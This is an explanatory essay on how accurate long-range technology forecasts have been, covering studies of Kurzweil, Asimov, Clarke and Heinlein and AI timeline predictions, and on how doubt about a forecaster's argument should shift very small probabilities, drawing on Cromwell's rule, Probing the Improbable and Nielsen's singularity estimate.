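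The same research company later did a follow-up study for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know how far to trust long-range forecasts. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) applied the 30% rule to forecasts from 16 documents, all looking at least ten years ahead. The forecasts covered population, the economy and the environment as well as technology. Of the 435 that Mullins's team could check, 152 (35%) succeeded. The success rate was 37% for technology forecasts and under 20% for economic forecasts, the lowest of any subject.

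Unlike the earlier study, this one found no decline in success rate for longer-range forecasts. The rate was 34% at ten years and 36% beyond twenty. But the window in which a forecast counts as successful widens with the horizon, from six years for a ten-year forecast to eighteen for a thirty-year one, so the similar rates don't mean that the distant forecasts were equally precise.

Mullins also checked 32 forecasts from *The Year 2000*, and 12 (37.5%) succeeded. That is fairly close to the 45% from Albright's panel, even though Mullins's team used a different rule and a different set of statements.

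### Kurzweil and three science fiction writers

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, known for bold predictions about computers, described the world of 2009, 2019 and later years in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers assessed them in random order, making 531 judgements, and could mark a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. About 42% of the judgements were "true" or "weakly true", 46% were "false" or "weakly false", and the volunteers couldn't classify the rest. A 2020 follow-up on the predictions for 2019 found that 52% were flatly false and that failures outnumbered successes by almost three to one.

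*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, by Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, summarises that follow-up and adds another count. Karnofsky has argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and a common reply is that people can't predict the long-run future. He wanted to test that reply on people who had thought about technology but had not become famous for being right. He chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because he vaguely remembered that people call them the "Big Three", and he asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions from their nonfiction. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three writers' published nonfiction. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions.

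Among predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead and had a clear result, Asimov got 44% right, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%. In 1964 Asimov predicted that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books, and that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground. Clarke wrote in 1949 that there would be robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983.

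Karnofsky finds Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad. He says one could call the three together mediocre but not clueless, which he considers fine for casual predictions by novelists. In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022), Arb concludes that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

| Study | Forecasts scored | What counted as right | Share right |
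|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Average panel grade of "good" or better | About 45% (computing and communication about 80%) |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements on military technology around 2020 | A working system anywhere, with partial credit | 76% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 technology forecasts | Event within 30% of the horizon | About 38% up to 10 years, 14% beyond |
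| Mullins | 435 forecasts in six fields, 10 or more years ahead | Event within 30% of the horizon | 35% (technology 37%) |
| Armstrong and colleagues | 172 statements by Kurzweil about 2009 | Volunteers' verdict of true or weakly true | 42% |
| Follow-up on Kurzweil, in Karnofsky | His predictions for 2019 | Verdict of true or weakly true | Failures outnumber successes almost 3 to 1 |
| Arb Research, for Karnofsky | Resolved predictions 30 or more years ahead | Graders' verdict, ambiguous cases left out | Asimov 44%, Clarke 47%, Heinlein 32% |

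### How Kurzweil can score 86%, 42% or 7%

A blogger who asked the same question as Karnofsky reached a much harsher conclusion. The blogger took names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid hand-picking them, and judged that every one had a poor record. The blogger put the accuracy of the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and Kurzweil's at 7%. Kurzweil's admirers quote 86%, which matches a count he commissioned that credits him with 127 of 147 predictions. The blogger graded Kurzweil on the Wikipedia list of predictions that one of these admirers had cited.

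Part of the gap comes from the choice of predictions. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. Life expectancy in the United States was then rising by about a fifth of a year annually, and it never came close to the predicted rate. Any grader would mark this prediction wrong, but it comes from an essay published two years after *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, so it can't affect a score based on the book.

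The strictness of the grading accounts for more of the difference in scores. Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 people would harvest unused computing power on the Internet to create virtual supercomputers "with human brain hardware capacity". Volunteers were already lending their idle computers to scientific projects, so a lenient grader can give credit for the main idea. A strict grader will ask whether any such network matched the capacity of a brain, and by what measure. Kurzweil's predictions sometimes failed because they were so specific, as Armstrong and colleagues note, so a vaguer forecaster with the same picture of the future would have scored higher.

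The science fiction writers' predictions are similarly hard to score. Clarke predicted in 1964 that, in perhaps fifty years, a man could conduct his business from Tahiti or Bali just as well as from London. Karnofsky marks this correct, assuming Clarke meant business calls, but someone who took "just as well" literally would mark it wrong. Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, "though a manned expedition will be in the works". The first part is plainly right. The second is right if plans on paper count, but doubtful if the ship has to be under construction.

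Even with the grades fixed, the accuracy score depends on how one counts the middle categories. Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 score 27% if only "true" counts as correct, and 48% if "weakly true" also counts and the unclassifiable judgements are excluded. Asimov's score is 44% if his 14 ambiguous predictions are excluded, 35% if they count as failures, and 56% if they count as successes.

For the 1999 book, the 42% is more trustworthy than either extreme because nine people judged the statements and Kurzweil was not involved. The 7% is one person's grading of a different list. But the poor result for 2019 fits the blogger's low opinion of Kurzweil's method, extending exponential trends in nearly every field, better than it fits Armstrong and colleagues' description of the predictions for 2009 as "surprisingly good". A trend that has slowed or stopped causes larger errors in a twenty-year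 forecast than in a ten-year one.

### Dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined forecasts of a future that is still contested. It used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for a machine with human-like abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint where the forecaster gave a range. Gaps of fifty years between two experts' dates were common. Excluding seven predictions beyond 2100, the standard deviation of the dates was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts.

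The two groups also favoured the same distance. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 put the machine between 16 and 25 years after the time of writing, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts. Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and they showed much the same pattern. (The data did not support another popular theory, that people predict the machine will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 people whose lifespan the researchers could estimate chose a date within five years of it.)

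Armstrong and Sotala conclude that nothing indicates that experts add any value on this question, though they say experts might still be more accurate. The spread of the 95 dates shows that most of them must be wrong by many years, whichever year turns out to be right. It doesn't show that experts are no better than anyone else, since two groups can disagree equally widely among themselves while one is centred closer to the truth.

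The resemblance to failed predictions is weaker evidence than it seems. Nobody had built such a machine by 2012, so every prediction that had come due had failed, and there were no successful ones for comparison. People who keep predicting the machine in twenty years will also eventually be right if it ever arrives. A twenty-year prediction made in 2012 gives 2032, which is in the decade where prediction markets now centre.

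### Why such studies teach so little

Muehlhauser, who commissioned the Mullins study, hoped to learn from this literature how far to trust long-range forecasts. He concluded, for seven reasons, that he could learn little of value from it.

Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. One from 1964 was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The Internet met that description in one decade if wide access means thousands of people, and in a later one if it means billions. Other forecasts are precise but hard to check. A 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000. Mullins's team had to guess whether it came true, because their sources gave figures for other years and left unclear what counts as a city. They left more than 300 of their 761 gradable forecasts unverified, partly for lack of time. If those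 were harder to get right than the rest, the true success rate is below 35%.

Forecasters also had little reason to try hard, since in most cases nobody seems to have planned to check their work. The studies don't show why some forecasts did better than others. Mullins reports that 48% of forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded, compared with 16% of those based on expert opinion. But 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report, while the trend forecasts came from three documents on space, agriculture and city populations. The experts may have done worse because of their method or because their questions were harder. Muehlhauser adds that past exercises may tell us little about forecasters who work differently, such as those trained in calibration.

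The two remaining obstacles matter most for the argument about contested futures. The first is that forecasters rarely said how confident they were. Kahn and Wiener came closer than most. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion giving each of their hundred innovations "a great likelihood", and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser thinks this means they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to happen, but he also considers a milder reading in which "great likelihood" could be as low as 65%. Their list of 25 "less likely" innovations supports the stronger reading. They gave those even odds, give or take a factor of five, which allows probabilities up to 83%, so the probabilities for the first hundred should be higher than that.

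The difference affects the Brier score, where lower is better. With 45 successes out of a hundred, a forecaster who gave every item 90% would score 0.45, and one who gave every item 65% would score 0.29. Giving every item 50%, which requires no knowledge, would score 0.25, so Kahn and Wiener would have done better that way on either reading. Karnofsky replies that this shows overconfidence, not a lack of insight. He thinks people often get 40 to 50% of their interesting predictions right and look foolish only because they present them as near certainties.

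His reply leads to the other obstacle, which is that nobody can tell whether 45% shows insight without a baseline, the score that a simple method or random guessing would have got. Imagine that someone in 1967 had listed a thousand conceivable inventions, and that a forecaster had picked a hundred as likely to arrive by 2000, of which 45 did. If only 100 of the thousand arrived, a random pick would have got about 10 right, so the forecaster did far better than chance. If 600 arrived, a random pick would have got about 60 right, so the forecaster did worse than chance.

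Nobody made such a list in 1967. The same doubt applies to the 80% for computers and communication, which may reflect good judgement or may only mean that people went on to build most of what anyone had imagined in that field. A poll of educated people at the time or a straight-line extension of past trends would have served as a baseline, but these studies rarely have either. Philip Tetlock avoided the problem in his forecasting tournaments by giving fixed answers to choose from, so that a random guess had a known score. Mullins compared the forecasts in her study with random guesses and found that every forecasting method beat them, but Muehlhauser does not find her model of a random guess convincing.

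Arb tried to make up for the lack of a baseline by having its graders rate each prediction from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). On predictions rated 4 or 5, Heinlein got 1 right out of 17, which supports Karnofsky's low opinion of him. Asimov got 10 of 21 and Clarke 14 of 24. Asimov and Clarke each scored slightly higher on these than on all their predictions, which is odd if the ratings measure difficulty. The graders were guessing, decades later, how surprising a prediction would have seemed, and one that came true in an unexpected way may look more daring in hindsight.

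### The missing count of dismissals

Almost every forecast in these studies is a prediction that something *will* happen, so a failed one is a false alarm or has the wrong date. The argument from poor forecasting depends instead on how often a technology arrives after experts have dismissed it.

A hit rate isn't enough to calculate that number. In the example of the thousand inventions, the forecaster predicted 100, of which 45 arrived, and left out the other 900. If 100 of the thousand arrive in all, 55 of those 900 do, or 6%. If 600 arrive, 555 of the 900 do, or 62%. The hit rate is 45% in both cases.

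Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, examined the "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* chose in 2001 and from 2003 to 2005. Only four had annual sales above $10 billion by about 2015. Eight technologies that the magazine had not chosen also passed that level, including smartphones at $400 billion and cloud computing at $175 billion. These are serious omissions, but they don't show that the editors expected those technologies to fail, because a list of ten technologies a year has to leave out nearly everything.

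Kott and Perconti say that perhaps the most profound limitation of their study is its lack of data on technologies that nobody predicted. Their list does include five negative forecasts, all from O'Hanlon. He expected no laser weapons on ground or air platforms, no electromagnetic guns, no battery-driven battlefield vehicles, no tanks lighter than those of the 1990s, and no networks able to distribute imagery on the battlefield. The last was clearly wrong, since soldiers were watching live video from drones well before 2020. The study gives no separate accuracy figure for these five forecasts, and five forecasts by one author would not establish a rate.

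Medical forecasts provide slightly more evidence. Kott and Perconti describe a 1981 exercise on mental health care that predicted that nine developments would occur and nine would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions proved right, but Kott and Perconti don't say how the five errors were divided, so the error rate for the negative predictions could be anything from zero to five in nine. *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy* (Finley and Parente, 2019) evaluates forecasts from 1987, when fifty professionals judged whether each of 31 developments in their field was likely. They were right about 80% of the time, and most of their errors were predictions of developments that did not happen.

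A 2001 forecast comes closest to a set of dismissals with numerical probabilities. In it, a panel of heart specialists and scientists estimated the chance that various treatments would be in wide use within twenty years. Shekelle and Goldman (2018), in *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, asked a new panel, which included some members of the old one, to assess the forecast after 17 years. Three treatments had received a median chance of 10% or less: transplants of animal hearts, a method of making the heart grow new blood vessels as a replacement for surgery, and a laser treatment that burns channels in the heart muscle. None had come into wide use. Doctors had been enthusiastic about two of them in 2001, so these were not easy dismissals. But three successes are very few, since even if half of all such dismissals were wrong, three in a row would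 be right one time in eight.

The same panel gave a 100% chance that magnetic resonance scans would replace the standard way of imaging heart arteries, but they didn't. It also failed to foresee two important innovations, including a way to replace heart valves through a catheter. The grading scheme is poorly suited to counting errors, because "directionally correct" can describe a treatment that arrived but had less effect than expected, or one that has not arrived.

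These sources contain a few other dismissals. Muehlhauser notes that *The Year 2000* also lists ten "radical possibilities" that Kahn and Wiener did not believe would happen by 2000, "or perhaps ever", but Albright's panel graded only the hundred likely innovations. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research in 1965. Armstrong and colleagues credit him with foreseeing that the optimism of the day would fade and that good chess computers were still a long way off, but fault him for concluding that digital computers might be near their limit. In 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space, which he has promised to grade every year until 2050. His first report, *Predictions Scorecard* (2019), may be the start of a useful record, though it covers only one person, who chose the questions and grades himself.

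No study appears to have sampled the dismissals of future technologies in a defined body of writing and counted how many turned out wrong. This would be harder than the studies above because most dismissals have no deadline, and a prediction that something will never happen can be proved wrong but can't yet be confirmed.

The result would also depend heavily on which dismissals the researchers included. Some of the predictions that Arb marked as correct for Heinlein were that certain things, such as time travel, won't happen. The blogger who gave Kurzweil 7% gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, largely for betting against other people's rash predictions. A sample full of such easy cases would make dismissers seem almost always right. To be of any use in this argument, the sample would have to include only technologies that informed people disagreed about at the time.

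## How doubt about a forecaster should change a probability

Even if somebody counted how often dismissals fail, what the count implied for a particular technology would depend partly on the probability the dismisser started from. In the most extreme dismissal, that probability is zero.

### Why the probability should not be zero

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, multiplies a claim's prior odds by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Suppose you give an invention one chance in a million, then see evidence that is a million times more probable if the invention is coming than if it isn't. You should end up at about even odds. If you had started at zero, you would stay there, because zero times any number is zero.

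For this reason the statistician Dennis Lindley advised against giving a probability of 0 or 1 to anything except logical truths and falsehoods. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 asked the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley would give even the claim that the moon is made of green cheese a probability of one in a million. He said that someone who gave it zero would remain unconvinced even if astronauts came back with samples of the cheese.

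A credence of zero also leads to bad bets. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) uses Frank Ramsey's assumption that someone with a credence of 0.3 in a claim may buy or sell, for 30p, a bet that pays £1 if the claim is true. Someone with a credence of zero may then sell that bet for nothing, so they can't gain and will lose £1 if the claim is true. If it is true, their credence also receives an infinite penalty under the logarithmic scoring rule.

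Philosophers call this general principle *regularity*. Hájek's *Staying Regular?* states it as "If X is possible, then the probability of X is positive". Greco's *Humility and Complexity* (2025) reviews two arguments for it. David Lewis argued that someone who violated it could never come to believe some propositions, however strong the evidence became. David Christensen argued that because people are fallible, even someone who has never made a mistake balancing a checkbook can't be certain of having made none this time.

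Most objections to regularity involve infinity. In one example, a lottery draws one of the whole numbers, each with the same chance. If every number has a chance of one in a billion, the first two billion numbers together have a probability of 2, which is impossible. Any other positive chance leads to the same problem. Defenders of regularity reply that each number has an infinitesimal chance, which is greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number.

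Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that infinitesimals don't help. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin once a second forever, and let x be the probability that every toss lands heads. The first toss must land heads, which has a probability of one half, and so must all the later ones. But the later tosses are also an endless series of fair tosses, starting one second later, so the probability that they all land heads should also be x. Then x equals half of x, so x must be zero. Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson's coin-flipping argument*, denies that the two series are alike in the way the proof requires.

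Hájek, in *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, rejects regularity as a requirement of rationality, arguing that every defence of it fails and that it conflicts with the standard Bayesian theory of rational action. Greco sets aside the puzzles about infinity and argues that regularity asks too much of human beings. There are far too many coherent hypotheses for anyone to assign a probability to each and update them all. People can reason with probabilities only after choosing a small set of possibilities to consider, and Greco thinks they should be open-minded when making that choice. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge without giving any probability to being a brain in a vat isn't being dogmatic.

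None of this supports giving a contested technology zero probability. It involves no infinite series, and informed people are already discussing it, so anyone who takes the question seriously has reason to include it among the possibilities. But Cromwell's rule and regularity require only a probability above zero, and one in a trillion satisfies both. At that probability, it would be worth spending only a dollar to prevent a loss of a trillion dollars. Evidence could still raise the probability, but reaching about even odds would take forty independent pieces, each twice as probable if the technology is coming as if it isn't.

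Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects to people who ignore this gap. He criticizes longtermism, the view that people today should give great weight to their effects on the distant future. Some longtermists rely on the "time of perils" hypothesis that the risk of human extinction is high now but will soon fall and stay very low. Thorstad says that when critics call the hypothesis implausible, its defenders assign it a probability such as 1% without offering new evidence, then say that 1% is enough for their argument. He compares this hypothesis to the "time of carols", a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. Nobody can rule that out either, but he would readily give it less than one chance in 10¹⁰⁰. He argues that countless strong claims about the future exclude one another, so most must have tiny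 probabilities.

Richard Chappell, whom Thorstad quotes, replied that he had only been explaining how expected value works, with illustrative numbers, and that the time of carols is far less credible than the time of perils. Another commenter added that the time of carols is far more specific. Thorstad is right about the arithmetic, since at most a hundred mutually exclusive claims can each have a probability of 1%. This counts against detailed stories about the far future. It counts less against a broad claim, such as that a machine more capable than humans will exist by 2100, because the only alternative to that claim is its denial. But we can't tell from the claim's breadth whether its probability is 1% or 90%.

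### The chance that the argument is wrong

A more promising way to get a probability large enough to matter is to ask what happens if the dismisser's reasoning is mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, it gives the probability on the condition that its own argument is sound. Write E for the event and A for the claim that the argument is sound. The probability a reader needs is

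P(E) = P(E | A) × P(A) + P(E | not-A) × P(not-A).

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(E | not-A) is the probability of the event if the argument is unsound.

Suppose an expert argues that a technology has a one-in-a-million chance of arriving this century, and you think there is a 10% chance that the argument is unsound. If you would give the technology a 5% chance without the argument, the formula gives 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.5%. That is about 5,000 times the expert's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound. If you would give the technology a one-in-100,000 chance without the argument, the same 10% doubt gives about two in a million. The table shows the results for other values, rounded, in chances per million.

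| Chance that the argument is unsound | Event has a 5% chance if so | Event has a 0.1% chance if so | Event has a 1 in 100,000 chance if so |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 100 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 25,000 | 500 | 5.5 |

In the last column, even a 50% chance that the argument is unsound leaves the probability below six in a million. A poor track record is a reason to raise P(not-A), which means moving down the table, but it doesn't help in choosing a column. The columns differ by a factor of about 450 to 4,500.

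Most of Ord and colleagues' discussion of error rates concerns P(not-A). They cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They regard this as a lower bound on serious flaws, since many flawed papers go unnoticed. Hospitals get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on them. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

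"Probing the Improbable" sorts mistakes in scientific arguments by whether they lie in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age failed because of the theory, since nobody knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model neglected the reactions of one form of lithium. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. A long argument can fail at many points. If each of 30 steps has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument has about a 0.3% chance of containing at least one error.

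The argument with about 30 steps concerned the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States. Some people feared that it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more strange matter. A 1999 analysis put the chance below two in a billion for each year of operation, partly because cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout history without destroying the Moon or the stars. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to notice if it had been destroyed.

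Ord and colleagues use the case to show that experts miss serious flaws, and it does show that. But when Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the flaw, they concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year, a lower limit than before. The original argument was unsound, yet its conclusion was still right as far as anyone knows. (The new argument could be unsound too, as Ord and colleagues note.)

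The Large Hadron Collider at CERN raised a similar fear about black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking in Oxford, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A number that small hardly affects the total probability of disaster, because even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake in the argument is vastly larger. The total depends mainly on the chance of a mistake and on how likely the disaster would be if there were one.

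Ord and colleagues calculate how small P(E | not-A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is unsound, would have to be for the collider's risk to be tolerable. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the overall probability of disaster, P(E), must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. With a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is unsound, P(E | not-A) then has to be below 0.15%. They admit that people have very little idea what value to give it, but say that going below 0.15% without a substantive argument would be overly bold. It is reasonable to demand such an argument from people who want to run a dangerous machine. But this isn't evidence that the probability is above 0.15%, since someone with very little idea of the value has no grounds for saying that either.

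Estimating P(E | not-A) means asking what you would believe if you had never heard the argument. For a disputed technology, the answer may depend on recent progress, what other informed people think and whether anyone has a plausible design. Two readers can agree that an expert's argument has a 10% chance of being unsound, yet one can put the technology's probability at 0.5% and the other at two in a million, because they disagreed about the technology before the expert spoke. A complete count of dismissals would be more informative, because the share that turned out wrong would already reflect both how often the arguments were unsound and how often the technology then arrived.

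Further arguments can reduce the doubt if they are independent. If two arguments against a technology rest on different assumptions and each has a 10% chance of being unsound, there is a 1% chance that both are unsound. In the example above, this lowers 0.5% to about 0.05%. Five experts who repeat the same argument don't reduce the doubt in this way. The safety study for the Large Hadron Collider made several arguments. It argued that black holes would decay, that any that didn't decay would be unable to shed their charge, and that if stable black holes grew quickly, cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars.

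### A million similar statements

*On Overconfidence*, a 2015 essay by Scott Alexander, argues that very low probabilities for a contested future are unreasonable. He wrote it after a research group published an online calculator for the risk from AI. The lowest probability users could choose for dangerous superintelligence within a century was 0.01%, and people complained that they wanted to enter something lower. One put the chance of even human-level AI this century at one in a million or less.

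Alexander replied that someone who claims a one in a million chance of being wrong should expect to be wrong about once in a million such statements. At 25 statements to a page, a million would fill about 27 books as long as *War and Peace*. The person would have to fill them with predictions about the next century of technology, many of them contradicting leading experts, and make only about one mistake. Alexander also imagines a bet that pays $1 for each correct statement and costs $1 million for each wrong one. Someone who was really wrong 5% of the time would lose about $50,000 per statement on average.

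He takes that 5% from experiments on confidence. In his summary, people who say they are 99% sure are wrong about 20% of the time, those who put their chance of error at one in 100,000 are wrong 15% of the time, and those who put it at one in a million are wrong 5% of the time. The figures go back to a 1977 study by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein. According to Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), the answers in that study that were wrong about 20% of the time had been given a probability of 1.00, not 0.99. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* says that people who reported being completely sure were right 70 to 85% of the time.

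Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein worried that people might not understand probabilities, so they ran another experiment that asked for odds on pairs of causes of death, such as leukemia and drowning. Answers given odds between 10,000 to 1 and a million to 1 were right about 85 to 90% of the time. Alexander's 15% fits this, and his 5% may be a little too generous to the most confident people. People were wrong far more often than their odds implied, yet they were confident enough to risk money on their answers.

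The experiments are less informative about how often a dismissal of a technology will be wrong, because their error rates can't simply be applied to inventions. Each question had two possible answers, so a person who knew nothing would be wrong half the time. But someone who knew nothing about technology and dismissed a thousand inventions, of which one arrived, would be wrong 0.1% of the time.

People also differ in how overconfident they are. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that people were overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones, although later researchers attributed most of that pattern to flaws in method. According to *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, weather forecasters, expert bridge players and oddsmakers, who regularly find out whether they were right, show little or no overconfidence. People who make predictions about the next century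 don't get that feedback, so they may still be overconfident.

Alexander acknowledges that some tiny probabilities are justified. Anyone can say that a particular lottery ticket has less than a one in a million chance of winning, and could list a huge number of other people who won't win either. He compares this to throwing darts at a board. If the board is half red and half blue, a player needs great skill to be nearly certain of hitting red, but if only a millionth of it is blue, almost any throw will hit red. A claim that is true in very few of the possible cases can therefore have a tiny probability even if nobody has much skill at predicting it.

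The size of the target is hard to judge. Alexander mocks the argument that, because about 150 million Americans were eligible to be president, Hillary Clinton had one chance in 150 million of winning the 2016 election. A better estimate would use polls and how often candidates with a similar lead had won. He is willing to be extremely confident in Pythagoras' theorem, because perhaps 5,000 comparable theorems have survived for an average of 200 years, or a million years in total, without anyone disproving one. He then adds a warning much like the one in *Probing the Improbable*. A group of investment bankers calculated that their strategy had one chance in 10¹³⁵ of missing its targets in a given year, but it failed in the financial crisis of 2007.

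With these exceptions, the test requires a model, such as a lottery with a known number of tickets. A person who says "one in a million" about human-level AI needs a model like that and rarely has one. But the test doesn't supply a replacement number, because the result depends on which million statements count as similar, which is the problem of choosing a base rate. Even a careful person would get many predictions wrong if leading experts disputed them, while someone who said "it won't happen" about every invention that anyone could describe would nearly always be right.

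### Keeping every step away from 0 and 1

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen does propose numbers. Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, divides the idea of a technological singularity into three events. People build a computer of at least human intelligence within a hundred years (A), such computers rapidly make themselves far more intelligent (B), and this transforms the world beyond recognition (C). Each event requires the one before it, so

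P(C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | B).

Nielsen thinks a reasonable person could put P(A) and P(B | A) anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and P(C | B) anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9. Someone who gave human-level AI a 1% chance would need a deep insight into how human thought differs from what computers do, which Nielsen didn't believe anyone had. Someone who gave it 99% would have to be equally sure that there was no unknown obstacle. Multiplying the lowest values gives 0.2%, and multiplying the highest gives just over 70%. He considers both ends extreme and offers narrower ranges for moderate people, which give a probability of roughly 1 to 50%.

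On this view, a sceptic can't call the probability of a singularity negligible without defending a strong position on at least one step. But as a commenter noticed, the numbers also depend on how Nielsen divided the story into steps. Suppose we add a step between B and C, in which the machines take an interest in the physical world instead of retreating into virtual ones. If the two steps that replace P(C | B) each get a range of 0.2 to 0.9, then P(C | B) ranges from 0.04 to 0.81. Without any new evidence, the limits on the final answer fall from 0.2% and 73% to 0.04% and 66%.

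Nielsen answered that the new equation is a probabilistic identity, so "nothing whatsoever changes". That is true for someone who already has a probability for C given B and can split it into two factors with the same product, but not for someone who gets the probabilities by applying a standard range to each step. The commenter's objection to that procedure is a good one. With ten steps, each between 0.1 and 0.9, the highest permitted answer is 35% and the lowest is one in ten billion. With 44 steps, the highest is less than 1%.

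Breaking an event into alternative routes has the opposite effect. If there are five independent ways to build a machine, and out of modesty we give each at least a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is at least 41%. With twenty ways, it is at least 88%. Applying the range of 0.1 to 0.9 directly to the singularity gives a minimum of 10%, fifty times the minimum Nielsen gets from three steps. Keeping every probability away from 0 and 1 therefore favours sceptics when the event is broken into many necessary steps and enthusiasts when it is broken into many routes, and the person applying the rule chooses which to list.

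Alexander's essay has the same weakness where he asks sceptics to consider particular routes to AI. If there is a 1% chance that genetic engineering produces people of extraordinary intelligence, and a 1% chance that they would then build human-level AI within the century, this route alone gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of such AI. If there is a 10% chance that getting from a rat's brain to a human one is mostly a matter of scale, and a 10% chance that researchers can build a machine at the level of a rat, that route gives a 1 in 100 chance. The exercise is useful because people often give an extreme number without thinking of such routes. But the results are only as reliable as the 1% and 10% estimates behind them, and a sceptic could reasonably ask where those came from.

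Nielsen denies that he would use his ranges for everything. Another commenter worried that the method would give a respectable probability to any unobservable object in space, and Nielsen discussed Bertrand Russell's teapot, which he placed in orbit around Saturn. He thought a lottery ticket was a better bet than the teapot, because very few spacecraft have gone to Saturn and their weight limits are so tight that somebody would notice a teapot aboard. He therefore has a model that supports a very low probability for the teapot, and he thinks sceptics of AI lack such a model. His case depends more on his claim that nobody understood intelligence well enough to justify an extreme probability than on the multiplication.

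### Moving overconfident forecasts towards the base rate

When forecasters have a record of overconfidence, a reader can also correct their probabilities without examining their arguments. This is called *recalibration*. Suppose a forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of a hundred inventions, and six arrived. The next time that forecaster gives 1% to an invention of the same kind, the reader should think 6%. If the forecaster also gave 90% to each of another hundred inventions, of which sixty arrived, a new 90% should become 60%.

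Where the record is too short for this, one can shift the forecast part of the way towards the base rate. The reason is clearest with a forecaster who knows nothing. If twenty of every hundred proposed inventions arrive, and the forecaster's numbers are unrelated to which ones do, each invention has a 20% chance whatever the forecast. Moving the forecasts to 50% would mean expecting fifty arrivals in every hundred. In the trivia experiments, 50% was the right figure to move towards only because each question had two answers, so a guess would be right half the time.

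A common way to make the shift uses odds, where a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The corrected odds are

(stated odds)ᵏ × (base-rate odds)¹⁻ᵏ,

where k is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how much trust the forecaster deserves. At k = 1 the forecast stays as it is, and at k = 0 only the base rate remains. The next table uses k = ½ as an illustration.

| Base rate | A dismisser's 0.01% becomes | A cautious 5% becomes | An enthusiast's 95% becomes |
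|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.3% | 7.1% | 59% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 19% | 81% |

The correction raises the dismisser's probability and lowers the enthusiast's in every row. Ord and colleagues likewise say that doubt about an argument lowers a very high estimate and raises a very low one. The cautious forecaster's 5% goes up or down depending on the base rate, so even an overconfident forecaster's low estimate isn't necessarily too low.

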